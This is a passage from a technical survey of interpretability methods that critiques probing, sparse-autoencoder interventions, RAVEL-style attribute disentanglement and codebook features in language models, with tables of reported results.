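Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, studied synonyms, antonyms, hypernyms and hyponyms. A hypernym is a more general word, as "animal" is to "dog", and a hyponym is a more specific one, as "beagle" is to "dog". They took 1,000 word pairs for each relation from WordNet, plus 1,000 unrelated pairs, and put every pair into three neutral sentences such as "The word A relates to B". No word from the training pairs appeared in the test pairs.

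They ran the sentences through Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. At each layer, they averaged the activations over each sentence's tokens and trained a linear probe to choose among the four relations and "unrelated". Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The table gives the accuracy at the best layer.

| Relation | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonymy | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
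| Antonymy | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Hypernymy | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Hyponymy | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Unrelated | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.93 |

Larger models did better, and antonymy was always the easiest relation. Diera and Scherp rank synonymy as the hardest, but in Llama synonymy scores almost the same as hypernymy, and it scores higher when averaged over all layers (0.72 against 0.66). Accuracy was highest around the middle layers but varied little with depth, so no layer seems to specialize in relations.

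A probe can succeed without the model representing the relation. WordNet's antonyms include pairs such as "happy" and "unhappy", which a probe could recognize by the prefix. Keeping the test words out of training prevents the probe from memorizing them, but the probe can still learn that a hierarchical pair tends to contain one very general word. That clue would separate hypernymy and hyponymy from the other relations, but not from each other.

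### Reversing the word order

Hypernymy and hyponymy sentences differ only in word order, which is hard to recover after averaging over tokens. If each word had the same activation in every position, both orders would give the same average. The probe therefore has to rely on traces of position in the activations, or on information that attention has copied from the earlier word to the later one.

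Diera and Scherp tested for direction by swapping the two words in each pair and changing the labels to match, so that a hypernymy pair became a hyponymy pair. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy before and after the swap.

| Original relation | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernymy | 0.69, 0.60 | 0.71, 0.63 | 0.88, 0.81 |
| Hyponymy | 0.67, 0.43 | 0.74, 0.45 | 0.89, 0.65 |
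| Unrelated | 0.67, 0.64 | 0.75, 0.71 | 0.91, 0.91 |

The paper concludes that the models favour hypernymy, since performance on hyponymy falls much more after the swap. But after the swap, the right answer for an original hyponymy pair is "hypernymy". If the rows group the pairs by their original relation, as the paper's caption suggests, the probe performed worst at recognizing hypernymy in new pairs. A probe that defaulted to "hyponymy" in uncertain cases would produce the same pattern.

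The paper is also inconsistent about which order counts as which relation. Its list of examples gives "dog" followed by "animal" as hypernymy, but its description of the reversal test gives "animal" followed by "dog". The test still shows that the probes partly depend on something other than direction, because a probe that relied only on direction would have done equally well after the swap.

### Injecting and removing latents

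Diera and Scherp then looked for the relations in public SAEs with 32,768 latents. For each relation, they ranked the latents by the absolute size of their weights in a linear probe and intervened on the top 256 in Llama or the top 296 in the smaller models. They measured the effect with the margin

LD = (logit of the target relation) − (highest logit among the other three relations),

which leaves out the "unrelated" class. A logit here is the score that the probe gives to a relation, not the language model's score for a token.

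To measure sufficiency, they injected a relation's latents into sentences with unrelated words. They recorded the average rise in LD and the change in flip rate, which is the increase in the share of sentences that the probe assigned to the target relation. To measure necessity, they set the same latents to zero in sentences that had the relation. They recorded the average change in LD and the drop rate, which is the share of sentences that the probe labelled correctly before the ablation and incorrectly after it. The table gives the results for Llama, with changes in LD in standardized units.

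| Relation | Injection: change in LD | Injection: change in flip rate | Ablation: change in LD | Ablation: drop rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonymy | +2.14 | 0.66 | −0.35 | 0.24 |
| Antonymy | +1.88 | 0.79 | −0.49 | 0.62 |
| Hypernymy | +3.07 | 0.69 | −0.18 | 0.35 |
| Hyponymy | +2.97 | 0.75 | −0.94 | 0.41 |

These figures come from the layer with the largest effect, so they are closer to a best case than to a typical result. The effects were much smaller in the other models. In GPT-2, injection raised the flip rate by at most 0.09, and no drop rate exceeded 0.14.

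### What the choice of latents guarantees

A linear probe's logit for a relation is a weighted sum of the latents it reads:

logit = b + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

Suppose a probe gives three latents weights of 3, 2 and 0.1, and each latent has an activation of 1. Setting the first to zero lowers the probe's logit by 3, while setting the third to zero lowers it by 0.1. Both effects follow from the probe's weights and would be the same even if the language model never used these latents. Latents chosen for their large weights are therefore likely to have a large effect on the probe when set to zero.

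Selecting latents by the size of their probe weights doesn't guarantee that setting them to zero will lower the logit. A latent that is already inactive has no effect when set to zero, even if its weight is large, and ranking by absolute size also selects latents with negative weights, whose removal raises the logit. The intervention also had to work on words the probe had not seen. GPT-2's weak results show that success was not guaranteed, and differences between relations can still reveal something about how the probe detects them.

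As a control, Diera and Scherp intervened on random sets of the same number of latents, which had less than a tenth of the effect. But 256 latents are under 1% of the dictionary, so a random set would usually miss the latents the probe relies on most. The control therefore shows that the probe's weights matter, but it doesn't show that the model uses the latents with the largest weights.

Diera and Scherp state that they measured the probe, not the model's outputs. Chanin and colleagues ran a test of outputs on the latent for "short". A similar test for hypernymy might ask the model for a more general word for "dog" and check whether ablating the hypernymy latents makes "animal" less likely.

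The results also depend on the wording of the sentence. Diera and Scherp tested Llama on a new sentence, "A occurs with B", and on the two words alone. Averaged over layers and relations, accuracy fell from 0.72 to 0.47 with the new sentence and to 0.55 with the words alone. Accuracy at the best layer rose from 0.84 to 0.92 with the new sentence and fell to 0.74 with the words alone. They interpret this as a sign that the relation is still available in the activations but the probe detects it less well. The best-layer scores support this, although choosing the best of 32 layers biases them upward. Injection was also less effective with the new sentence, raising the flip rate by 0.48 instead of 0.72.

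*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses a stricter test for relation latents. It chooses one latent for each of five relations and fixes the activation level that counts as a detection. It then tests the latent on documents that express the relation without its usual cues, and on documents that contain the cues but not the relation. The score is the average of the detection rate on the first set and the correct rejection rate on the second. A latent that responds only to cues would score 0%, though one that never fires would score 50%. An equivalent test for antonymy would include antonyms without the prefix "un", such as "happy" and "sad", and unrelated pairs in which one word starts with "un".

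### Is hypernymy redundant and hyponymy compact?

Diera and Scherp conclude from the ablation results that Llama stores hypernymy redundantly across many latents, so removing some of them does little harm. They argue that hyponymy depends on a compact set of latents. The injection results don't separate the two relations, so the evidence for this difference comes from ablation.

Ablation reduced the margin about five times as much for hyponymy as for hypernymy (0.94 against 0.18), but the drop rates were close, at 0.41 and 0.35. Part of the gap in drop rates may come from the probe's accuracy, because a sentence can count as a drop only if the probe labelled it correctly before ablation. If the accuracies of the earlier probes (0.84 and 0.75) are a rough guide, ablation overturned about 49% of the correct labels for hyponymy and 47% for hypernymy.

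A small change in margin can overturn many labels if the sentences were already near the boundary. A drop from 0.1 to −0.1 changes a sentence's label, but a larger drop from 3 to 1 does not. Hypernymy may therefore have lost over a third of its labels to a small change because those sentences had small margins from the start, which would make the signal weak rather than robust. Drop rate and change in margin also match poorly for antonymy, which had the highest drop rate but only about half of hyponymy's change in margin.

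Ablation reduced the margin less for hypernymy than for hyponymy in all three models, which gives some support for an asymmetry, though in Pythia the hypernymy effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Redundancy could explain the smaller effect, but the probe may also recognize hypernymy partly from the inactivity of latents for other relations, and setting an inactive latent to zero changes nothing. A direct test of redundancy would remove the top latents and train a new probe on the rest. If hypernymy is encoded redundantly, the new probe should still detect it.

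The evidence for compactness is weaker. Diera and Scherp used 256 latents for every relation in Llama, so the experiment cannot show that hyponymy needs fewer latents than hypernymy. Many SAEs also have fewer than 256 latents active on a token.

The choice of set size suggests that the signal is spread across many latents. The paper compares nine set sizes, from 32 to 320 latents, and uses the smallest that had at least 90% of the effect of 327 latents, or 1% of the dictionary. If the effect grew in proportion to the number of latents, reaching 90% would take about 294. The size chosen for Pythia and GPT-2 was 296, the next size tested, while Llama needed more than 224. If a few latents carried most of the signal, 32 might have been enough. These figures are averages over the four relations, so the signal for hyponymy alone could be more concentrated, but the 256-latent ablation does not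 establish that it is.

### Separating facts about the same entity

Facts about entities allow a better test, because researchers can check whether an intervention changes the model's answers. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a method can change one attribute of an entity without changing the others. It uses Llama 2 7B and five types of entity, including cities, verbs and Nobel laureates.

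Suppose a researcher has chosen the latents expected to represent a city's continent. The model reads "Paris is in the continent of", and the researcher replaces the values of these latents at the last token of "Paris" with their values for Tokyo. The model should then answer "Asia". The same replacement in "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as "French". The Cause score is the share of prompts on which the chosen attribute changes as intended, and the Isolation score is the share on which the other attributes stay the same. The overall score is the average of the two.

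A method that changes nothing therefore scores about 50, with a Cause score near 0 and an Isolation score near 100. A method that always changed every attribute would also score 50, with 100 for Cause and 0 for Isolation. The SAE scored 48.6 on entities that were not used to choose the latents and 46.8 on new prompts. The best method, MDAS, which learns a set of directions by training directly on the outcomes of such interventions, scored 60.1 and 65.6.

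The average hides two kinds of failure, which the results for new cities make clear.

| Attribute | SAE: Cause | SAE: Isolation | MDAS: Cause | MDAS: Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 70.0 | 40.4 | 65.6 | 82.7 |
| Continent | 15.2 | 82.5 | 69.2 | 92.1 |
| Language | 5.0 | 91.8 | 51.7 | 86.4 |

The SAE's latents for country usually changed the country, but they often changed other attributes too. Its latents for continent and language mostly changed nothing, not even the attribute they were supposed to change.

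Country and continent are especially hard to separate because a country implies a continent. A perfect score requires the model to place Paris in Japan while keeping it in Europe. If a latent for France also writes the direction for Europe, as in absorption, replacing that latent will change both the country and the continent. Some of the difficulty may lie in the language model rather than the SAE, since Huang and colleagues found that country and language were difficult to separate with every supervised method they tried.

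The SAE also had disadvantages. Huang and colleagues trained it on a relatively small sample of 100,000 Wikipedia sentences per entity type. They chose its latents with a classifier that predicts the attribute. This has the same weakness as ranking latents by probe weight, because the latents that best predict a continent may not be the ones the model uses to answer. MDAS optimized the interventions directly.

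### Choosing latents by their effect on the model

In *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) removed that last disadvantage by training a mask to select the latents that best changed a city's country while preserving its continent, or the reverse. They tested four public SAEs on 40 cities whose country and continent GPT-2 small correctly predicted. For comparison, they applied the same kind of mask to the individual numbers in the activation (the "neuron" baseline) and trained DAS, the supervised method that MDAS builds on.

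DAS scored about 95%, so GPT-2 has directions that separate the two attributes almost completely. The best SAE, a TopK model from OpenAI, matched the neurons at about 70%, and the other three SAEs scored lower. When Chaudhary and Geiger targeted the country at layer 1, they got the intended country 95% of the time with OpenAI's SAE but preserved the continent only 51% of the time, compared with 96% and 46% for the neurons. Learning a sparse dictionary therefore brought little benefit over using the original activation for this task.

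Some SAEs lost the facts before any intervention. When Chaudhary and Geiger replaced GPT-2's layer 1 activation with each SAE's reconstruction, the model kept 95% of its knowledge of the cities with OpenAI's SAE, but only 56%, 67% and 1% with the others. No choice of latents can recover a fact that the reconstruction leaves out, so a low score can mean that an SAE lost the information, not that it mixed the attributes together.

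The training and test sets contained different pairs of cities but drew on the same 40 cities, so a mask could succeed by picking out latents for particular places. This made the test easier, but the SAEs still fell well short of DAS.

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the RAVEL test in 2025 with SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, again training a mask on the outcomes of interventions. They tested the country, continent and language of cities, and the country of birth, field and gender of Nobel laureates. A supervised method combining MDAS with a mask scored 0.87, an estimate of what is possible. Every newer SAE design beat the old ReLU SAEs, and Matryoshka SAEs scored highest in the usual range of L0. Poor results from 2024 therefore do not apply equally to newer SAEs.

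Scores also improved with a higher L0, and they kept improving above 400, well beyond the range that most researchers use. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that strong sparsity causes feature composition, forcing several concepts into the same latent, which would make it hard to change one without the others.

It is less clear that reducing absorption helps separate attributes. C²R reduced absorption in Jin and colleagues' tests but left the RAVEL score about the same. *AdaptiveK* (2025), an SAE that adjusts its number of active latents to the complexity of the text, scores well on RAVEL in its developers' evaluation. Neither result shows which property of a dictionary makes attributes easier to separate.

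A good RAVEL score also doesn't show that the selected latents contain all of the model's information about an attribute. Karvonen and colleagues point out that changing a few latents can be enough to alter an answer even when many others carry the same information. They therefore added Targeted Probe Perturbation, which sets the latents for one class to zero and measures the accuracy of probes for every class. If those latents contain most of the information about the class and little else, only that class's probe should fail. Applied to the WordNet relations, this test would show whether removing the hypernymy latents also makes hyponymy harder to detect, though it would still measure the accuracy of probes rather than the model's answers.

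### Latents for relations in factual recall

RAVEL is about what the model represents about an entity. To answer "What is Alice's birth date?", the model must also represent which relation the question is about. *AlignSAE* reserves latents for relations, which makes it possible to test whether a single latent can control the answer.

Its main experiment used a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on the invented biographies of 1,000 people, with questions about six relations, such as birth date, university and employer. To swap one relation for another, the experiment added the decoder direction of the new relation's latent, multiplied by a strength α, to the model's activation. For one question about a birth date, adding the university direction changed the answer from a date to "Wesleyan University".

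In layer 6, swaps gave the right answer for the new relation 85% of the time at α = 2, 54% at α = 1 and 23% at α = 10. The paper's abstract gives a success rate of 94.8%, which does not match its detailed results. About three quarters of the failures at α = 2 were still answers of the right kind. In one failure at α = 10, a swap from university to major produced "Geography" instead of "Physical Therapy". So the latent often determined the kind of answer even when the model did not retrieve the right one for the person.

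An ordinary SAE did not represent each relation with just one latent. The paper calculates an effective number of latents, which is 1 if one latent has all of a relation's average activation and N if N latents share it equally. For the ordinary SAE, this number was in the hundreds to thousands for each relation. However, the measure also counts latents that fire on every question regardless of the relation, such as ones for question words. For AlignSAE, the formula covers only the six reserved latents, so the result could never exceed 6. The gap between the two SAEs is therefore partly due to how the paper measured it.

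Another comparison gives better evidence that detecting a relation differs from controlling it. Without the penalty that keeps the reserved latents from being correlated with the rest, the most active reserved latent was still the right one for about 70% of questions, but swaps succeeded less than 5% of the time. A harder task used two-step questions, such as "Who is the classmate of the mentor of Barbara?" A linear probe identified the relation almost perfectly, but adding the probe's directions changed answers less often than using AlignSAE's latents. A probe's success, including that of Diera and Scherp's probe, therefore doesn't guarantee an effect on the model's output.

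These results all come from a small model, invented data and short lists of relations, so they may not hold for larger models or ordinary text.

### When the relation and the entity take effect

In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) studied how relations take effect in four pretrained models with about 3 to 8 billion parameters, using whole activations instead of SAE latents. The prompts covered facts, such as capitals and languages, and word changes, such as plurals and past tenses.

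In one test, Agarwal gave the model a prompt asking for the capital of France, but replaced its activation at the final token with one from a prompt asking for the language of France. If the model answers "French", the replacement has changed the relation. In another test, the activation came from a prompt asking for the capital of Japan, and the answer "Tokyo" shows that the entity has changed. Agarwal tested every other layer and counted each effect as starting where at least 40% of the replacements worked in two consecutive tested layers. The relation took effect 10 to 16 layers before the entity. In Llama 3 8B, for example, the relation took effect at layer 10 and the entity at layer 20. At a threshold of 50%, the gap was only 4 to 10 layers, so the order is more certain than the size of the gap.

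The answer "French" could also mean that the activation already contained that word. Agarwal therefore took the activation from a prompt about the language of Japan. At the layer where this worked best in each model, the answer was "French" 79% to 86% of the time and "Japanese" at most 11%. At these layers, the activation mainly carried a request for a language rather than a particular answer.

Information about France was available much earlier, but at the country's own token. Replacing the activation there changed the answer 90% to 100% of the time in early layers, while replacing the one at the final token had almost no effect. In late layers, the pattern reversed. This fits the design of RAVEL, which intervenes at the entity's own token. It also fits AlignSAE, which reads the final token of the question and had its most successful swaps in the middle layers. Diera and Scherp average over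 all the tokens, which would blur such differences.

Replacing a whole activation cannot show whether a relation corresponds to one latent or to hundreds. Agarwal came closer by averaging the differences between activations for prompts with the same entity but different relations, then adding the resulting direction in the middle layers. This gave the intended answer 62% to 77% of the time, compared with at most 1.5% for random directions. A single direction can therefore switch these models from one relation to another, but an SAE need not have a latent that points along it. A researcher could test whether a few latents are enough by transferring only their values from the language prompt to the capital prompt and checking whether the model still answers "French".

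## Codebook features: making a language model use discrete codes

Researchers train an SAE on a language model that has already been trained, so the SAE can miss information that the model uses, as several SAEs did with facts about cities. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, instead changed the language model. Parts of their models can pass on only sums of vectors from a fixed, learned list called a codebook. Each vector is called a code, or codebook feature, and is either on or off. The codes therefore carry all the information that those parts pass on. This changes the language model and usually makes it somewhat worse.

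### Replacing an activation with codes

The method builds on vector quantization, an old data-compression technique that replaces a vector with the closest entry in a fixed list. In 2017, van den Oord and colleagues used it in an autoencoder called the VQ-VAE. Tamkin and colleagues placed codebooks inside a transformer, at the outputs of its attention heads, MLP layers or both. Each head or MLP layer has its own codebook, typically with 10,000 codes.

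When a head or MLP layer produces an activation a, the codebook compares it with every code c_i by cosine similarity:

sim(a, c_i) = a·c_i / (|a| |c_i|)

It then replaces a with the sum of the k most similar codes. The rest of the network receives only this sum.

Suppose a codebook has the codes (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and k is 2. For the activation (2, 1), the similarities are 0.89, 0.45 and 0.95, so the codebook outputs (1, 1) + (1, 0) = (2, 1), which happens to equal the activation. The activation (4, 2) points in the same direction, so it also becomes (2, 1) and its larger magnitude is lost. The activation (1, 1) matches the third code perfectly, but the codebook must add a second code because k is 2, so the output is (2, 1) or (1, 2). The rule ranks each code separately rather than choosing the combination that reconstructs the activation best.

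An ordinary model would cope badly with such errors, so Tamkin and colleagues start from a pretrained model and finetune all of it with the codebooks in place. The loss is

L = L_LM + λ · MSE(C(a), a),

where L_LM is the usual loss for predicting the next token, C(a) is the codebook's output and λ is 1. The second term keeps the codes close to the activations they replace. Cosine similarity ignores length, so without this term the codes could grow during training and make it unstable. Only the codes change in response to the second term, because letting it alter the rest of the network harmed the model.

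The choice of codes changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Tamkin and colleagues use a straight-through estimator, which passes the gradient back through the choice unchanged. Only the chosen codes receive gradients. With this method, they trained networks of up to 24 layers with codebooks in every layer.

Finetuning the model was essential. Freezing a 410-million-parameter model and training the codes only to reconstruct its activations, which is closest to how an SAE works, gave a next-token accuracy of 28%, compared with 46% for the full method. Training the codes on the language-model loss while the model stayed frozen gave 31%. Much of the discrete structure in the codes therefore comes from the finetuning and was not already in the model.

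### How codebooks differ from SAEs

An SAE latent can have an activation of 0.52 or 5.2, and a researcher has to decide whether 0.52 means that a feature is weakly present, possibly present or absent. A code is either active or inactive, so this question doesn't arise, and unrelated information cannot pass through the code at low strength. However, properties such as sentiment come in degrees. A codebook model can approximate them by combining codes or using different codes for different levels, but a researcher would then have to recognize that those codes form one scale.

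The second difference is which model the researcher studies. An SAE leaves the language model unchanged, so a correct finding about the SAE's latents applies to the model that people use. A finding about codes applies to the finetuned model, which may work differently from the original.

A codebook's bottleneck is also part of the model's computation, whereas most of the SAEs discussed so far read the residual stream from outside it. The codebook is applied just before a head or MLP layer adds its output to the residual stream. If only the attention heads have codebooks, the MLP layers still write continuous vectors that later layers can read, so the codes describe everything the attention heads write but not everything the model computes.

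Tamkin and colleagues calculate how much information a single codebook can carry. Choosing one code from 10,000 takes 14 bits, choosing eight takes 91 and choosing 100 takes 804. By comparison, 1,024 numbers stored at 4-bit precision take 4,096 bits. A layer with 16 attention heads and eight active codes in each can send up to 1,456 bits, so its bottleneck is still tight, but looser than that of a single codebook with eight active codes.

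A researcher can add an SAE's reconstruction error back to the model's activations, but a codebook model loses whatever its codes cannot express, which makes its predictions worse. The codebooks also slow the model down. The 410-million-parameter version generated text at about half its original speed, even with a fast search library.

### A finite-state machine with known features

Tamkin and colleagues built a finite-state machine to test the method where the true features are known. It had 100 states, numbered 00 to 99, and could move from each one to any of ten others with equal probability. The training sequences listed the states digit by digit, so the model had to learn which pairs of digits formed a state and which states could follow each one.

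The transformers had four layers, four attention heads per layer and 128-dimensional activations. The table shows how often the models' top prediction for the next token was correct and how often the transitions in their generated sequences were valid. Even a perfect model would often guess the next token wrong, because the machine moves at random.

| Codebooks | Codes per codebook | Active codes (k) | Next-token accuracy | Valid transitions |
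|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 46.36% | 96.77% |
| Attention only | 2,000 | 1 | 46.33% | 96.39% |
| Attention and MLP (the version analysed) | 10,000 | 1 | 45.27% | 63.65% |
| Attention and MLP | 2,000 | 4 | 46.04% | 76.32% |
| Attention and MLP | 20,000 | 16 | 46.32% | 91.53% |
| Attention and MLP | 20,000 | 128 | 46.38% | 95.82% |

The codebook model that the paper interprets made valid transitions only 63.65% of the time, compared with 96.77% for the model without codebooks. Random digits would be valid 10% of the time, so the codebook model had still learned much of the state machine. But the clearest interpretability results come from the version that performed worst. The version that nearly matched the original model used 128 codes at a time in a 128-dimensional space, which is hardly sparse.

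Tamkin and colleagues found two kinds of codes in the last three MLP layers. State codes fire on the second digit of a particular state, as when code 2543 in one layer fires on the 0 of state 40. State-plus-digit codes fire on a particular digit when it follows a particular state, and the machine allows 686 such combinations. An MLP layer's output has only 128 dimensions, too few for each state and combination to have its own neuron.

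The state codes detected states with an average precision of 97.1%. The most precise neuron for each code, at the same recall, averaged 70.5%. This shows that the codes separate features that overlap in the neurons. But neurons are a weak baseline, because a neuron is already expected to respond to several things under superposition. A linear probe or an SAE on the original network would have been a harder test.

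### Swapping one state for another

Tamkin and colleagues then tested whether the codes affect the model's predictions. They replaced the active code in each MLP layer with the code for a different state and compared the model's next-token probabilities with those it normally gives for that state. They measured the difference using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical.

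Across 500 random transitions, swapping the state codes moved the predictions most of the way to those of the new state. Swapping the state-plus-digit codes made them almost identical to the new state's predictions. Changing the codes in a single MLP layer, or in all the attention layers, had a much smaller effect, so the model stores state information mainly across several MLP layers.

The size of the effect is partly due to the experiment's design. With k = 1, the active code is the layer's entire output, so the experiment replaced everything the MLP layers produced. Copying the full MLP output from another prompt might change an ordinary model's predictions similarly. With a codebook, however, one stored vector works for a state wherever that state appears, and a researcher can find the vector by checking when each code fires.

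### Codes in language models

Tamkin and colleagues also finetuned two language models with codebooks. They finetuned a one-layer model with 21 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and the 24-layer Pythia-410M on WikiText-103, a dataset of Wikipedia articles. The table compares their loss and next-token accuracy with those of ordinary finetuned models.

| Model | Loss | Accuracy |
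|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, no codebooks | 1.57 | 59.27% |
| TinyStories, attention codebooks, k = 8 (analysed) | 1.66 | 57.91% |
| TinyStories, MLP codebooks, k = 100 | 1.57 | 59.47% |
| WikiText 410M, no codebooks | 2.41 | 50.52% |
| WikiText 160M, no codebooks | 2.72 | 46.75% |
| WikiText 410M, attention codebooks, k = 8 (analysed) | 2.74 | 46.68% |
| WikiText 410M, attention codebooks, k = 64 | 2.55 | 48.44% |
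| WikiText 410M, MLP codebooks, k = 100 | 3.03 | 42.47% |

Adding codebooks reduced performance only slightly on TinyStories. On WikiText, the version the researchers analysed predicts text about as well as an ordinary model with 160 million parameters, so the codebooks cancelled the benefit of having two and a half times as many parameters. Using 64 codes recovered about half of the lost performance. MLP codebooks did worse until the researchers divided each activation into 16 parts with a codebook for each, which reduced the loss to 2.57. That version uses 16 × 64 = 1,024 codes in each layer, as many as the model has dimensions.

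Many codes fit simple descriptions, such as names starting with B, years in the 2000s, or units of area. Others fire on tokens near the relevant word instead of on the word itself. In a model trained on TinyStories, a code for fighting can fire on "the" but not on the word "quarrel" next to it, perhaps because the model stores information about a passage on nearby tokens and retrieves it by attention.

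To measure accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues picked codes that seemed to have simple meanings and wrote text patterns to match, such as one for four-digit years starting with 2. The codes' average precision was over 30% higher than that of the best neurons at the same recall. But the researchers wrote the patterns after looking at the codes, which they acknowledge favours the codes. Because recall was matched, the comparison also does not penalize a code for missing some examples of its pattern, as absorption causes SAE features to do.

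Most codes in the one-layer model had an understandable meaning, but many in the larger model did not. Tamkin and colleagues suggest using larger codebooks, since a larger model probably represents more features than its codes can cover.

### Steering the topic

The researchers also used codes to change what the models wrote about. They looked for codes active on more than half of the tokens in a passage, then chose by hand the ones that kept appearing in passages on the same topic. They turned these codes on at every token while the model generated text.

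In a milder version of the intervention, the topic codes in each attention head replaced the active codes least similar to the activation. In a stronger version, eight copies of one topic code replaced all eight active codes in the head. The table gives the share of generated WikiText passages that mentioned the topic.

| Topic | Topic codes | Heads containing them | No steering | Some codes replaced | All codes replaced |
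|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | 18 | 4 | 2.5% | 55.0% | 75.0% |
| Football | 18 | 8 | 7.5% | 47.5% | 95.0% |
| Films | 12 | 5 | 27.5% | 42.5% | 90.0% |
| Songs | 17 | 11 | 20.0% | 32.5% | 85.0% |

On TinyStories, the milder intervention alone raised mentions of dragons from 2.5% to 65% and mentions of fire from 2.5% to 100%. The topic often appeared only after many words, where it suited the story. In the WikiText model, changing four to eleven of the 384 attention heads was enough to redirect most of the output.

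The scoring was lenient because a passage counted if it contained any one of a few words. Any use of "game" counted as a video game, and "player" or "league" counted as football. Tamkin and colleagues did not measure how much steering harmed the writing, but they say the steered stories were often incoherent. They also claim that codes have the advantage of not requiring anyone to choose a strength, unlike steering vectors. But the best WikiText results needed eight copies of a code, which is equivalent to turning it on at eight times its normal strength.

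### How general or specific the codes are

The finite-state machine shows why codes can become specific. With k = 1, a single code has to represent everything the layer passes on about a token, so the layer needs a code for the combination of "state 18" and "the digit 3" rather than a separate code for each. This combined code is an extreme form of feature composition. If two codes could be active at once, 110 codes, one for each state and each digit, could in principle cover all 686 combinations.

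Each codebook had 10,000 codes, but only 11 were ever active in the first MLP layer, 1,027 in the second, 943 in the third and 247 in the fourth. The first layer's codes identified the current digit. The second layer had enough codes to give each of the 100 states and 686 combinations its own, but the fourth had too few, so different cases had to share codes.

Pairs of combinations that activated the same code had much more similar next-token probabilities than random pairs. The machine has 1,000 possible transitions, so each of the 686 combinations has about 1.5 possible next digits on average. Many have only one, and a layer close to the output can represent all those that lead to a 9 the same way. The right granularity therefore depends on the layer, and a code that seems to mix unrelated states may stand for a shared prediction.

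In this experiment, the model used only a fraction of its available codes. In SAEs, more latents usually bring more splitting, but here there were few distinctions in the machine for a large codebook to capture. Starting with fewer codes made the model less accurate, even though most codes in the larger codebook ended up unused.

Codes match concepts less neatly in language models. The video-game topic had 18 codes in four heads, so a single head often had several codes for it. These may represent narrower parts of the topic, as in feature splitting, or be near-duplicates, and the steering test doesn't distinguish between the two. In another head, a code for months fires only when the month follows a preposition, a narrower category than most people would choose. Each discrete code is clearly on or off, but the concepts the codes represent don't necessarily match human categories.

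### Evidence that codes can be inconsistent

In *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited*, Eaton, Balloch and colleagues (2024) dispute the idea that quantization alone produces interpretable units. They studied IRIS, an agent that learns to predict how its environment will change and represents each image with codes from a list of 512. The environment was Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft.

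To find where each code was focused, the researchers used Grad-CAM, which estimates which parts of an image influenced a part of a network. They cut out those regions and compared them using an image classifier. If a code stood for water, for instance, its regions should look alike. A few codes did focus consistently on grass, water, stone or the numbers in the player's inventory, but for most codes, the regions were barely more similar to one another than randomly chosen ones.

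Eaton and colleagues had to discard 90% of cases because Grad-CAM gave a value of zero everywhere. Their classifier was trained on photographs, so it may have missed similarities between small pieces of a game screen.

Their explanation is still relevant to language models. IRIS learns to reconstruct the whole image from a combination of codes, and each vector it quantizes can contain information from the entire image. Nothing in its training rewards it for giving water its own code. Language-model codebooks also lack such a reward, since they are trained for accurate prediction and closeness to the activations. In the finite-state machine, those goals happened to favour one code per state. In the 410-million-parameter model, many codes have no clear meaning, which suggests that the same goals produce meaningful codes less reliably on ordinary text.

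### Testing on-or-off activations separately

Codebook features differ from SAEs in several ways, so comparing the two would not show what the on-or-off rule contributes. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) tested that rule separately. They took TopK SAEs, set every active latent to 1, and did not change the language model. They did the same with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP layer's output from its input.

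One ordinary latent fired inside the documentation of Python code in the top 70% of its activation range, but fired in a wide variety of other contexts at lower strengths. Binary latents were meant to fix this problem, since they can't represent different meanings with different strengths.

In SmolLM2-135M, a small open model, binary latents got better descriptions on average than ordinary ones, but replacing activations with their output increased the model's loss more. The binary versions also had more latents that fired very often. In one layer, the most frequent was active on over half of all tokens and had no evident meaning, while no ordinary latent was active on more than 10%. When Quirke and colleagues weighted each latent by how often it fired, the binary versions lost their advantage and often scored worse. They suspect that the information once carried by weak activations had moved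 into these frequent latents.

An ablation test suggests that the poorly described latents matter. The researchers grouped the binary latents by how well their descriptions scored, with about the same number of firings in each group. Removing any one group raised the loss by a similar amount, except that two groups with very high scores had a larger effect.

Binary transcoders did better in the larger SmolLM2-1.7B. They scored 0.80 on one description test even after weighting by frequency, compared with 0.66 for ordinary transcoders, though this was a single training run. In the smaller model, binary transcoders also detected labelled concepts better than ordinary ones in three of the four layers tested. Quirke and colleagues still do not recommend binary latents for most purposes.

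A binary latent for words about searching had perfect description scores but failed to fire on several uses of "search", so latents with on-or-off activations can still have unexplained gaps. The test rarely reveals such misses because its comparison text is random.

*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty aimed at frequent latents. A latent that fires on a share p of the tokens in a batch adds −p log₂ p to the penalty, which is 0.07 for a latent that fires on 1% of tokens and 0.5 for one that fires on half. Cho and colleagues report that none of their latents fired too often and that their latents were more interpretable than those of the SAEs they compared. However, the penalty returns to zero for a latent that always fires, and they also rescale activations by how informative each latent is, so some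 of the improvement may come from how they count active latents. They also scored the latents' descriptions with their own method.

### Codes that link two layers

*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses codes to describe what happens between two layers. The residual stream carries much of the same information from layer to layer, so separate dictionaries for each layer find many of the same features. The paper's system, CLVQ-VAE, assigns each word's activation in a lower layer (such as layer 8) to one of 400 codes. A small transformer then tries to reconstruct the activations in a higher layer (such as layer 12) from those codes. The language model stays frozen during training.

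The transformer that does the reconstruction can also read the original lower-layer activations, so the codes are not a strict bottleneck here. Garg and colleagues intend this extra route to carry fine detail and leave the main concepts to the codes. But because of this route, accurate reconstruction would not show that the codes had captured those concepts.

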